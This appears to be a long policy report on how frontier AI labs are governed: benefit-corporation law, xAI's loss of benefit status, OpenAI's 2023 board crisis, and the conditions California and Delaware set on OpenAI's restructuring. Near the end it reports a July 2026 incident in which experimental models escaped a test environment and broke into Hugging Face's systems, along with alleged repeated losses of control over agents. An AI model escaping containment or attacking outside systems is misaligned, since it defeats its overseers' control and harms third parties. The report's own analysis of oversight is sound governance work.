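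The third premise fails under Delaware's default rules. Shareholders who want to drop the public benefit need a board resolution, but they elect the directors and can usually replace them. Dammann points out that the mission also gives buyers a reason to take over the company. If a PBC gives up large profits for the public benefit, a buyer can profit by acquiring control, converting it into an ordinary company, ending spending on the mission and reselling the shares. Shareholders do not need to convert the company if they can persuade the directors to give the benefit little weight.

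A company can fix some of the weaknesses of PBC status in its charter. It can require a supermajority to end the status, make lawsuits easier, or give a special share to someone with no stake in its profits, as Anthropic has done with its trust. These additions would provide most of the protection, and a company could adopt many of them without being a PBC.

Michael Dorff, a law professor who has written a book on public benefit corporations, calls the statutes "good reinforcement tools but not good enforcement tools." Joo (2026), in *A Response to Becoming a Public Benefit Corporation by Michael Dorff*, agrees with that description but views the statutes less favorably, concluding that they at best help companies that already want to behave responsibly. That seems true of the Delaware statute too, though the help has some value at a lab whose directors face heavy pressure from investors.

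### Studies of PBCs

Dammann examined whether listed PBCs strengthen their charters. The study covers all nineteen that had traded publicly by the end of 2023, excluding shell companies that had not yet acquired a business. Seventeen had the financial data needed for a comparison. Dammann matched each with twenty ordinary Delaware companies of similar size that had been public for the same number of years, making 340 matches in all.

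Only four of the nineteen charters required a supermajority to end PBC status or change the stated benefit. Thirteen of the other fifteen used supermajority clauses to protect different provisions, so the companies' lawyers had not overlooked such clauses. None of the nineteen made it easier for shareholders to sue over the public benefit. All seventeen matched PBCs had clauses limiting directors' liability, as did all the ordinary companies.

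PBCs also shielded directors from shareholder pressure about as much as ordinary companies did. On an index that counts six kinds of protection, such as staggered terms, PBCs averaged 5.06 and ordinary companies 5.00.

Dammann is nevertheless fairly optimistic. Nine of the nineteen companies had classes of shares with different voting rights, which can keep founders in control, and twelve had certification from the nonprofit B Lab for themselves or their operating subsidiaries. Counting these and the supermajority clauses, sixteen had at least one meaningful signal of commitment. Companies whose law firms had more experience with listed PBCs tended to have stronger charters, so Dammann expects practice to improve and advises legislators to wait before tightening the rules.

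The count of sixteen overstates how well these companies protect their missions. As Dammann acknowledges, certification concerns a company's past record, and founder control protects the mission only while the founders support it. Of the three safeguards, only the supermajority clauses directly restrict a later change of mind, and four companies had them. The sample is also small, and the study measures what charters contain rather than how the companies behave.

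In *The Future or Fancy?*, Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon (2021) examined whether investors avoid the form, using data on 295 Delaware PBCs that received investment between 2013 and 2019. Venture capital funds had put more than $2.5 billion into these companies, and the investors included mainstream, top-tier firms as well as specialists in social causes. They suggest that PBC status may be a secondary factor in these investors' decisions.

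This should reassure founders who worry that the status will deter investors. But investors may accept the status partly because they do not expect it to cost them much, and the study's funding figures cannot show whether that is so. The study also predicted that investment in PBCs would stay concentrated in small, new firms for the medium term, but OpenAI and Anthropic have since become very large exceptions.

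### How xAI gave up its benefit status

Elon Musk's xAI shows how little can prevent a lab from giving up its benefit corporation status. It was a Nevada benefit corporation rather than a Delaware PBC, and Nevada's rules on giving up that status are stricter than Delaware's.

SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a record from Nevada's business portal, shows that X.AI Corp. filed its articles of incorporation on March 9, 2023. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* reported that xAI's stated purpose was to do significant good for society and the environment overall. That wording does not mention AI safety. According to the same article, Nevada law required xAI to publish an annual report on its public impact, which is more than Delaware requires of a PBC.

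xAI had given up its public benefit status by May 2024, about fourteen months after its formation. Many outsiders did not notice, and a year later a Fortune (2025) article on OpenAI's restructuring still listed xAI among AI companies with that status.

No count of the shareholders' vote appears to be public, but Nevada law sets a minimum. Under Justia's *2019 Nevada Revised Statutes* (2019), a benefit corporation ends its status by amending its articles, which requires a "minimum status vote." Justia's *2021 Nevada Revised Statutes* (2021) defines this as at least two-thirds of the votes of every class or series of shares, including classes that normally have no vote. If xAI followed the law, holders of at least two-thirds of each class agreed to drop the commitment. An investor with 34% of a single class could have blocked the change, even if Musk had most of the votes overall.

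A higher voting threshold did not preserve xAI's status as a public benefit corporation, because only shareholders could vote and no regulator, employee or member of the public had to consent. The threshold of two-thirds of each class is also higher than Delaware's current default, so a Delaware PBC without extra protection in its charter could give up that status more easily than xAI did.

xAI was already a for-profit company before the change, since benefit corporations are for-profit. In April 2026, during the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, a lawyer asked Musk whether running an AI company for profit was a safety risk. Bloomberg Government reported that Musk said it "creates some safety risk" and agreed that this applied to xAI.

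*Nevada Revised Statutes Title 7. Business Associations; Securities; Commodities § 78B.120*, published by FindLaw, requires the same two-thirds vote of every class for a merger that ends a company's benefit status, or for a sale of substantially all its assets outside the ordinary course of business. xAI's benefit status had ended almost two years before SpaceX acquired the company in February 2026, so the acquisition did not trigger this requirement.

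## Formal and effective power: the dismissal and return of OpenAI's chief executive in 2023

A person's formal power is whatever the law and a company's governing documents allow that person to do. Effective power is what the person can do without unacceptable consequences. A board may have the formal power to dismiss a chief executive but lack the effective power, for instance because the staff would leave. People with no vote can have a lot of effective power if the company cannot do without them.

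OpenAI's board encountered the difference between formal and effective power in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days. The episode is unusually well documented because former directors and executives later testified about it under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that a judge dismissed the lawsuit in May 2026.

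### Five days in November

In 2023 a nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., controlled OpenAI's for-profit business. Its six board members were Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chair; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. In its announcement of the dismissal, OpenAI (2023) described the nonprofit as "the overall governing body for all OpenAI activities" and said that the independent directors held no equity. A nonprofit has no owners, so no shareholders could vote the directors out. Microsoft had invested $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

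On Thursday, November 16, the other four directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*). They announced the decision the next day, saying that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board," which hindered the board's ability to do its job. They also removed Brockman as chair but expected him to stay as president. He quit the same day, and *AI coup* (SiliconANGLE, 2023) noted reports that three more people had left, including the director of research.

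By Saturday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had lawyers at Microsoft drafting papers for a new company to employ OpenAI's staff, according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial, defends partnership with OpenAI*. OpenAI's directors meanwhile considered a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over. Sutskever recalled under oath in October 2025 that he had opposed the merger, that the other directors were much more open to it, and that the talks ended very quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*).

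On Sunday the board replaced Murati, who wanted Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch, and said in a statement that it stood by its decision. Nadella then offered all of OpenAI's employees jobs at Microsoft under Altman. More than 750 employees, out of about 770 according to press reports, signed a letter threatening to accept. Murati was the first to sign, and Sutskever signed too. Many employees also had money at stake. According to press reports at the time, OpenAI had been preparing to let them sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt.

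On Tuesday, November 21, the board agreed to rehire Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor joined as chair and Larry Summers as a director. When OpenAI announced the new board, it gave Microsoft a non-voting observer and promised an independent review. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but did not at first rejoin the board. Altman wrote to the staff that the company had lost no employees or customers.

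### The board's reasons

Taylor and Summers chose the law firm WilmerHale to conduct the review. Over three months, the firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary, which attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust between the board and Altman rather than to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal." The directors had dismissed him quickly, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting him respond, and they had not expected to destabilize the company. The new board then declared its full confidence in Altman and gave him back his board seat.

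OpenAI did not publish the full report, as OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted. That makes the findings hard to assess, especially since the two directors who oversaw the review had joined the board as part of the settlement that brought Altman back. Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence. Shivon Zilis, a former director whom Musk's lawyers represented at the trial, complained that the firm had not told the public what really happened, according to live coverage by Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026).

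The trial revealed that Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but thought it impossible until several directors left and the majority of the board was no longer "obviously friendly" to Altman. He then wrote a 52-page memo at the independent directors' request. It began by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati.

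Toner testified that no single event had caused the dismissal. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes her describing a pattern that involved "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight." She had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. McCauley, in testimony reported by The Mendocino Voice (2026), said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." Altman denied being dishonest. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, he spoke of "misunderstandings" and said he had not been trying to deceive the board.

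Some of the testimony did concern safety procedures. Murati testified that Altman had told her, wrongly, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether he was telling the truth. This is compatible with WilmerHale's finding, because the directors do not seem to have thought that a particular model was dangerous. They thought they could not rely on the chief executive to tell them whether the company had followed its own safety process, and a board in that position cannot oversee safety well.

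The evidence the directors had in 2023 was weaker than what the court later heard. Sutskever had not spoken to the company lawyer whose views the memo described, and he conceded that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety review. He had believed what Murati told him, and he testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge."

### Why the dismissal did not last

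Stokel-Walker wrote three years later that the episode suggested the mechanisms for overseeing AI companies may be weaker than they appear. There is a good case that OpenAI's structure failed. McCauley had understood it as a way to resist pressure from investors, yet an investor and a group of employees, none of whom had a vote, got the dismissal reversed in less than a week.

Under terms the nonprofit had accepted, Microsoft by 2023 supplied OpenAI's supercomputers and held an exclusive license to commercialize its technology, although OpenAI kept the right to do so as well, according to Piedmont Exedra. Microsoft could therefore offer the staff a place to continue much the same work. The board kept its right to dismiss the chief executive, but Microsoft's contracts made using that right much more damaging.

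Still, nothing in OpenAI's structure forced the directors to give in. No court overruled them, and Microsoft could not outvote them. A different explanation is that they had enough power but used it badly, and much of the record supports this. Nadella testified that he could not get clear answers from them about their reasons, and called the affair "amateur city," according to Courthouse News. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* reported that Shear, the chief executive they had just hired, threatened to resign unless they produced evidence of wrongdoing. Murati, the source of much of their evidence, testified that they had not followed "a process that could be trusted." Sutskever agreed that the process was rushed, and blamed the board's inexperience.

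The directors had some excuse for secrecy before the dismissal. Sutskever had kept the memo from Altman because he feared that if Altman learned of the discussions about removing him, he would "find a way to make them disappear." A longer inquiry, with interviews of senior staff, would have been hard to hide. But the need for secrecy does not explain why the directors gave so few reasons afterward, when Altman already knew and they badly needed support.

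One could also argue that the system worked. The board removed the chief executive and then chose to settle. The settlement kept Altman off the board for a few months and produced an outside review. The new directors also tightened the conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline.

This reading is right that the directors had a choice, but it makes the result sound better than it was. Three of the four who had voted for the dismissal lost their seats, and Altman got his job back at once. If the directors wanted a new chief executive whom they could trust to keep them informed, they did not get one. Murati testified that problems with Altman's management continued after he returned. Sutskever called his change of sides a "Hail Mary" to save the company from destruction.

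The directors could have accepted OpenAI's destruction. According to Sutskever, when executives told them that OpenAI would not survive without Altman and that its collapse would be inconsistent with its mission, Toner replied that it could be consistent. Early on Monday, Murati texted Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits." In principle, a charity's board is in a stronger position here than an ordinary company's board, because its purpose is to serve a mission rather than preserve a business. But letting OpenAI collapse might not have stopped the work that worried the board, because staff who moved to Microsoft would have continued it under Altman, with no nonprofit above them.

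The board probably lost support so quickly because of its own mistakes, and Microsoft's offer meant it could not survive without that support. Better preparation would have helped but might not have been enough. Neither the directors nor the people who defeated them answered to voters, so there was no political accountability for the outcome.

### What a board needs to use its power

The most basic requirement for effective power is information. OpenAI's directors had authority over the whole organization, but they could not have delayed ChatGPT's release for more safety tests if they did not know it was coming. Zilis testified that the entire board had voiced "extreme concern" about this. Toner said she was not surprised, because she was used to the board not being well informed.

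A board also needs its own people to check what it hears. The old board had advisers, but it relied heavily on a memo by Sutskever that drew on screenshots from another executive. The memo suggested several people for the directors to interview, but Sutskever did not know of anyone who had followed this up. The new board had an outside law firm investigate the same events for three months. Lawyers working for the old directors could have asked the company's lawyers whether they had cleared GPT-4 Turbo to skip the safety review. The answer would have given the board either a specific charge that it could defend in public or a reason to doubt the memo.

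The directors named Murati as successor without securing her support for the dismissal. According to Toner, Murati did not want to serve unless the board could "legitimize" the decision, and did not realize that her own support would have done much to legitimize it. Murati served for two days and Shear for another two. A board with a willing successor who has seen the evidence and is prepared to defend the decision can at least promise the staff some stability.

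Employee support matters more at a frontier lab than at most companies, because rivals will quickly hire researchers who leave. Sutskever had not expected the employees "to feel strongly either way." Directors cannot consult several hundred people about a secret decision, but they can prepare an explanation for them and work out beforehand who stands to lose money. The OpenAI board's decision threatened a share sale that mattered to many of the employees it needed to persuade.

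Finally, a board needs to know what its largest investor and supplier will do. Within a day of the announcement, Nadella's lawyers were preparing somewhere else for OpenAI's staff to work. The directors could have sounded out Microsoft first, though that risked a leak. They had more leverage earlier, when OpenAI was negotiating Microsoft's investments and could still ask what would happen to the technology, computers and staff if the board dismissed the chief executive.

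## Control by a charity: OpenAI and the conditions set by two attorneys general

A charity has no shareholders to vote its directors out, so American states rely on their attorneys general to hold charities to their purposes. OpenAI began as a charity, so when it set out to reorganize in 2024, it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose the plan. They used that position to obtain 20 commitments. Several of these concern the release of models, a sale of the company or a change to its mission, which makes this one of the clearest cases of elected officials setting conditions on how a frontier lab makes decisions.

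### Why a charity needs an official's acquiescence

A charity's directors hold its assets for a charitable purpose. If they sell those assets too cheaply or use them for something else, no investor loses money, and the people who should have benefited may never find out. The attorney general can act on their behalf. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries under Delaware law, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity." The California Attorney General's (2025) memorandum with OpenAI cites a state law on supervising charities. It also covers out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets in California, as OpenAI does.

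OpenAI's nonprofit controlled a business that might become one of the most valuable in the world, and it had a claim on part of the profits. A restructuring would exchange both for shares and new legal rights. The directors who acted for the nonprofit also oversaw the business, so they might accept too little in return. An attorney general who thought they had accepted too little could ask a court to stop the deal, and few investors want to buy into a company while that threat remains. Microsoft, which had rights under its contracts with OpenAI, also had to agree.

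An attorney general's acquiescence is weaker than a legislature's consent, because a decision can go ahead without it. An attorney general who objects must normally persuade a court, so if the two attorneys general had done nothing, OpenAI could have restructured as it liked. Charity law let them ask whether the nonprofit would keep to its purpose and get a fair price, but not, as a legislature could, whether any company should be building this technology. Since their leverage came from charity law, they could not have used it to impose similar terms on Meta or Anthropic, which no charity controls.

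Voters elect the attorney general in both states, which provided some political accountability. But those voters are a very small share of the people with an interest in the outcome. Delaware's attorney general represented all of humanity but answers to voters in a state of about a million people. The two offices also negotiated in private and announced the final terms on the day the deal closed, so voters could judge the result but had little chance to influence it.

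### From nonprofit to public benefit corporation

OpenAI's founders set it up as a Delaware nonprofit in 2015. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it added a for-profit business to raise money. The nonprofit managed this business and would receive any profits above a cap on what investors could earn.

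In the autumn of 2024, news emerged that OpenAI wanted to change this structure. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review on October 9. The plan OpenAI announced in December would have created a PBC to "run and control OpenAI's operations and business," while the nonprofit did charitable work in areas such as health care and education. Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics, pointed out in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the nonprofit would have had no more power over the company than any other minority shareholder. The attorneys general would therefore have lost nearly all their oversight of the business.

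On May 5, 2025, OpenAI changed course and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Jennings's office attributed the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California. OpenAI's account is compatible with this, since Taylor wrote that the company made several changes as a result of the discussions and was better for them. Elon Musk was also suing OpenAI, and outside critics were campaigning against the plan, so it is hard to say how much of the change was due to the attorneys general.

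Negotiations continued for several more months. Delaware hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, partly to check that the nonprofit was getting a fair deal. The restructuring closed on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, and a warrant entitling it to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

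The table, which draws mainly on the comparison by Not For Private Gain, shows what changed.

| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome in October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the business | None beyond a minority shareholder's | Appoints the directors and can block decisions on safety grounds |
| Mission and profit | Mission came first | At best, directors would balance the two | Mission alone counts in safety decisions; directors balance the two elsewhere |
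| Nonprofit's financial interest | About 2% of the equity, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion, or 9–19% of the equity | 26% of the equity, plus the warrant |
| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | Not mentioned | No special right |

The attorneys general achieved a lot compared with the December 2024 plan, but the nonprofit lost powers it had under the 2019 structure: its direct management of the business, its claim to profits above the caps and its right to decide what happens to AGI. The loss of the profit caps is hard to value because OpenAI has not published their details or the full terms of the warrant.

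### What the California memorandum requires

The OpenAI Foundation's control rests on a special share called Class N stock. As long as the Foundation holds it, only the Foundation can appoint OpenAI Group's directors, and it can remove them. According to Not For Private Gain, shareholders can also dismiss a director with two-thirds of their votes, but they cannot remove more than a third of the board this way in any twelve months. They could therefore remove a director they considered too cautious, but the Foundation would choose the replacement.

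OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval before it can:

- change its corporate governance guidelines;
- change the part of its charter that states its mission;
- sell material assets or go through a "deemed liquidation event," a term that usually covers a merger or sale of the company;
- issue more Class N stock;
- create other shares that can vote in elections of directors, with an exception for some issues of Class B stock;
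- change its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the holder of the Class N stock.

These are true rights of consent, but a charity holds them rather than a legislature. Under the memorandum, the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N stock, which would end the Foundation's sole power to appoint directors and its six vetoes.

None of the six vetoes mentions training or releasing a model. For those decisions, the memorandum relies on a rule about what directors may consider and on the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the Foundation's board.

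The rule requires OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. A director could not properly cite investors' displeasure as a reason to oppose a delay. But because the mission is to benefit humanity, a director could argue that people will benefit from an early release, or that OpenAI can serve its mission only if it earns enough to stay ahead of less careful rivals. The second argument would let directors consider money as a means to the mission, and a court would struggle to tell whether a director sincerely believed it. The memorandum does not define "safety and security issues," except to make clear that they include everything the SSC's members decide in that role.

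The SSC began as an advisory body. OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May 2024, gave it 90 days to make recommendations to the full board, and named Altman as one of its first four members. That September, the board set out broader powers for it in a resolution that OpenAI has not published. Under the memorandum, the SSC can require measures to reduce risk, including halting a release, even if the model is within the risk limits that would otherwise permit its release. OpenAI Group had to sign a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The company must give the attorney general a copy of the contract, and the Foundation must give notice before making any material change to the committee's authority.

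The chair of the SSC cannot be a director of OpenAI Group. The current chair is Zico Kolter, who was director of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University when OpenAI announced his appointment to its board. He can attend all meetings of OpenAI Group's board and its committees, and he receives the same regular information as its directors, along with anything else they are told about safety. This partly addresses the difficulty OpenAI's old board had getting information from managers. But Kolter's right is mainly to information that reaches OpenAI Group's board, so if managers do not tell that board about a problem, he may not hear of it either.

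The memorandum also contains terms meant to keep the Foundation independent of the company it controls. By late October 2026, at least one director besides Kolter had to serve only on the Foundation's board. Directors who serve on both boards must have annual training on their separate duties. The company must provide the staff, research and technology the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about those needs. Most of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board decides which directors qualify.

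Two further terms require OpenAI to keep outsiders informed. OpenAI Group must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. Its senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year.

Finally, the Foundation must give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the mission in the company's charter, a significant reduction in the Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The notice does not count as filed until it contains all the material facts, and the attorney general can hire experts to review it at the Foundation's expense. The attorney general's consent is not required, but the notice period allows three weeks to study a proposal and, if necessary, go to court.

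Neither side can end the memorandum without the other's written agreement, and a court in San Francisco would hear any dispute over it. OpenAI therefore cannot drop these commitments as easily as a board can rewrite a safety policy.

Delaware's Statement of No Objection contains most of the same terms. Not For Private Gain (2026) lists a Delaware equivalent for every California commitment it examined except two, which keep OpenAI's headquarters and charitable assets in California. Delaware's notice requirement does not cover a move of headquarters either. This makes sense because the nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware's authority would survive a move to Texas, which might weaken California's.

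### The four test decisions

| Decision | Control inside OpenAI | Role of the attorneys general |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training a model | The SSC oversees safety in model development, but the memorandum does not spell out a power to stop a training run | No advance notice |
| Releasing a model | The SSC can halt the release | No advance notice |
| Selling control | The Foundation must approve in writing | 21 days' notice |
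| Changing the mission | The Foundation must approve in writing | 21 days' notice |

The attorneys general have the clearest role in changes to the company's ownership or purpose, which are rare and slow enough for a lawyer to review. They have much less influence over decisions about models, which OpenAI makes all the time. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could in principle intervene if the SSC allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons, since its members would be breaching their duties to the charity. But they would have to learn of the decision before the release, and nothing in the memorandum ensures that they would.

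The SSC's power over training is uncertain. Its approval right covers actions "relating to safety and security," which could easily include a risky training run or test. The contract between the company and the Foundation may settle the question, but OpenAI has not published it.

On paper, the mission is well protected against change, at least in the company's charter. The memorandum protects the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain, a critic of the restructuring, rated OpenAI as compliant on this point. *OpenAI Report Card*, another assessment by critics, accuses OpenAI of removing references to safety from its mission during the restructuring, but this complaint seems to be about the wording of OpenAI's public mission statement.

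### The record since October 2025

The best evidence that the SSC uses its power is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. According to the transcript, as quoted by Not For Private Gain, he said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of a model. On many other occasions it asked for more information before its final review, which also caused delays. Kolter said there had been no pushback. His account leaves out which models the committee delayed, for how long and why. The lack of resistance might mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has not yet asked them to give up much.

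In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed a more serious incident, outside the release process, in which experimental models had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Staff had seen warning signs weeks earlier, but OpenAI realized that its models were responsible only after Hugging Face had reported the attack. It is not publicly known whether anyone had told the SSC about the signs, and a committee that mainly reviews finished models could easily have missed them.

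OpenAI later said that the SSC would oversee its investigation of the incident. The committee's members are part-time directors, so how well it can do this depends partly on staff. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help oversee the company. Most of the Foundation's visible hiring was for grants and general operations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Nonprofit Names Leaders, Aims to Spend $1 Billion in 2026* (2026) covered the first senior appointments that March, and Inside Philanthropy reported that the Foundation still had no executive director by mid-year.

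The Foundation can demand staff from the company, and the Foundation's board makes the final decision on what it reasonably needs. So if the SSC lacks help, it is probably because the Foundation's directors have not insisted on it. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization." He may have been speaking loosely in answer to a question about research staff, but his description fits poorly with an arrangement in which the nonprofit has the final say on safety.

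In September 2026 OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, still did not mention the SSC's power to stop a release, although OpenAI had promised in August to update it. In May 2026 the company had published a narrower framework to comply with California's SB 53 and European rules. The narrower framework mostly covers models released outside the company, while the Preparedness Framework also covers models used inside it. OpenAI therefore faces legal penalties for breaking the commitments in the narrower framework, but not for breaking those in the broader one.

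The requirement for another Foundation-only director had a more substantial result. In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. On September 9, about six weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known AI alignment researcher who led alignment work at OpenAI until 2021. He joined the SSC and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card* describes this as the bare minimum and suspects that it was a public relations move after the July incident.

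The timing of Christiano's appointment suggests it may have been only for show, but his public statements would make him hard to dismiss as a company loyalist. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He also wrote that joining was not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behavior and results they can verify. However, he is one of only two people on the Foundation's eleven-member board who are not also directors of the company.

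OpenAI had not published an annual report by early September 2026, and none appears to have become public by early December, more than a year after the deal closed. The memorandum requires a report "at least annually" but sets no date for the first, so OpenAI might argue that it has until the end of 2026. Anthropic, which is under no such agreement, published a *Public Benefit Report* (2026) with comments from its trust.

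Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI compliant with five of 20 commitments and presumably compliant with eight more, for which there was no sign of a breach. It rated three as potentially noncompliant: the mission-only rule, the resources for the Foundation and the independence of the company's directors. The other four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due, and Christiano's appointment has since settled one of them. Although these ratings come from opponents of the restructuring, they identify no definite breach. The large number of presumptions matters more, because people outside OpenAI cannot check most of what it promised.

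The California attorney general has more access than the public, but apparently not enough. On November 16, 2026, Bonta sued the Foundation and the company over the July incident and OpenAI's testing practices. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and refused to give investigators detailed information. According to the complaint, OpenAI had admitted to losing control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. According to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the suit appeared to single the company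 out for a challenge every major lab had identified, and that OpenAI had dealt constructively with Bonta's office.

No court has yet ruled on these allegations. Bonta brought the case under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which also apply to companies that no charity controls. If the complaint is right that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with already public material, the regular meetings had not given the attorney general's office the information it needed.

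### The critics' case and OpenAI's replies

Critics object most to the overlap between the two boards. The Foundation controls the company only if its directors are willing to overrule the company's directors, and nine of the Foundation's eleven directors sit on both boards. As Foundation directors they must be loyal to its mission, but as company directors they must weigh shareholders' interests in every decision that is not about safety. Not For Private Gain argues that if these directors are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to appoint and remove company directors means very little.

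OpenAI responds that the two roles do not conflict. The company has the same mission as the Foundation, and Taylor argues that this lets the mission and commercial success advance together. Overlap also has a practical advantage, because a separate board of part-time outsiders would know less about the company. OpenAI's experience in 2023 showed how badly a poorly informed board can use its powers.

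The disagreement is about how often safety and profit conflict. If they rarely do, having the same people on both boards is efficient. The attorneys general evidently thought that they sometimes do, because they forbade directors from considering profit in safety decisions. Overlap between the boards is most harmful when safety and profit conflict. Christiano and Kolter reduce the problem on the SSC, but two people cannot outvote the Foundation's full board, which appoints the company's directors.

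The Foundation's wealth creates a related conflict. By September 2026 its shares were worth close to $200 billion, and the warrant would give it more if the price rose tenfold. Taylor sees this as a benefit because a more successful company means more money for charity. Critics worry that it gives the SSC a reason to favor speed when caution would be better for the public. Both effects are real, and the mission-only rule does not fully remove the conflict, because directors can regard a richer charity as good for humanity.

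Some directors also have personal interests. *OpenAI Report Card* lists a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, held shares. It also notes that Taylor runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner. These interests do not prove that anyone acted improperly, but they make it more troubling that the board itself decides which directors are independent.

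Critics also complain that important terms are secret. OpenAI has not published the SSC's contract with the company, the resolution that defines its authority, or the agreement on staff and resources. Some public promises may also be hard to enforce. The OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles separate from the company's certificate of incorporation, commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The attorneys general made the company adopt these principles, but Not For Private Gain points out that the commitment is not in the certificate, where it would bind the company.

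OpenAI has responded to the July incident mainly with more outside scrutiny and stronger safeguards. On the day California sued, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four research organizations would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems from inside the company. Their work could give the SSC information it has lacked. The program is voluntary, though, and the assessors cannot stop a release.

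Taylor has called the restructured OpenAI "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry." The claim has some merit. Lévesque (2026) observes in *Public Good or Private Gain?* that the leading AI companies all claim to benefit humanity, but that at most of them no public official has a special duty to hold them to it. At OpenAI, two attorneys general have that duty. The quality of the arrangement therefore depends heavily on how much they know and how much time they are willing to spend on one company.

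### What a public listing would change

In June 2026, OpenAI made a preliminary filing to sell shares to the public, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). According to the research firm Sacra, the company was aiming for a valuation of more than $1 trillion and a listing by 2027, and in September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, citing concerns about AI safety. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reported that within days of the filing, 42 state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI over user safety, data practices and child protection.

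A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control, because the Foundation would still appoint every director through its Class N stock. The company would also generally need the Foundation's approval to sell the public a new class of shares that could vote for directors. The memorandum would entitle the attorney general to 21 days' notice only if preparing for the listing involved one of the changes it specifies, such as a charter amendment that weakened the Class N rights. Investors might well ask for such an amendment. The Foundation's directors would decide whether to agree, and most of them are also directors of the company, a role in which they want the listing to succeed. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm in advance that the Class N powers and the SSC's contractual rights will survive a listing.

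The shareholders' power to remove directors could matter more after a listing. If every share has one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, the other shareholders would need about 90% of their own votes to reach two-thirds of all shares. If new shares reduced the Foundation's stake to 20%, they would need about 83%. That would still be hard to reach, but large funds that vote alike could do it more easily than a scattered group of early investors, and directors might become more careful about angering them.

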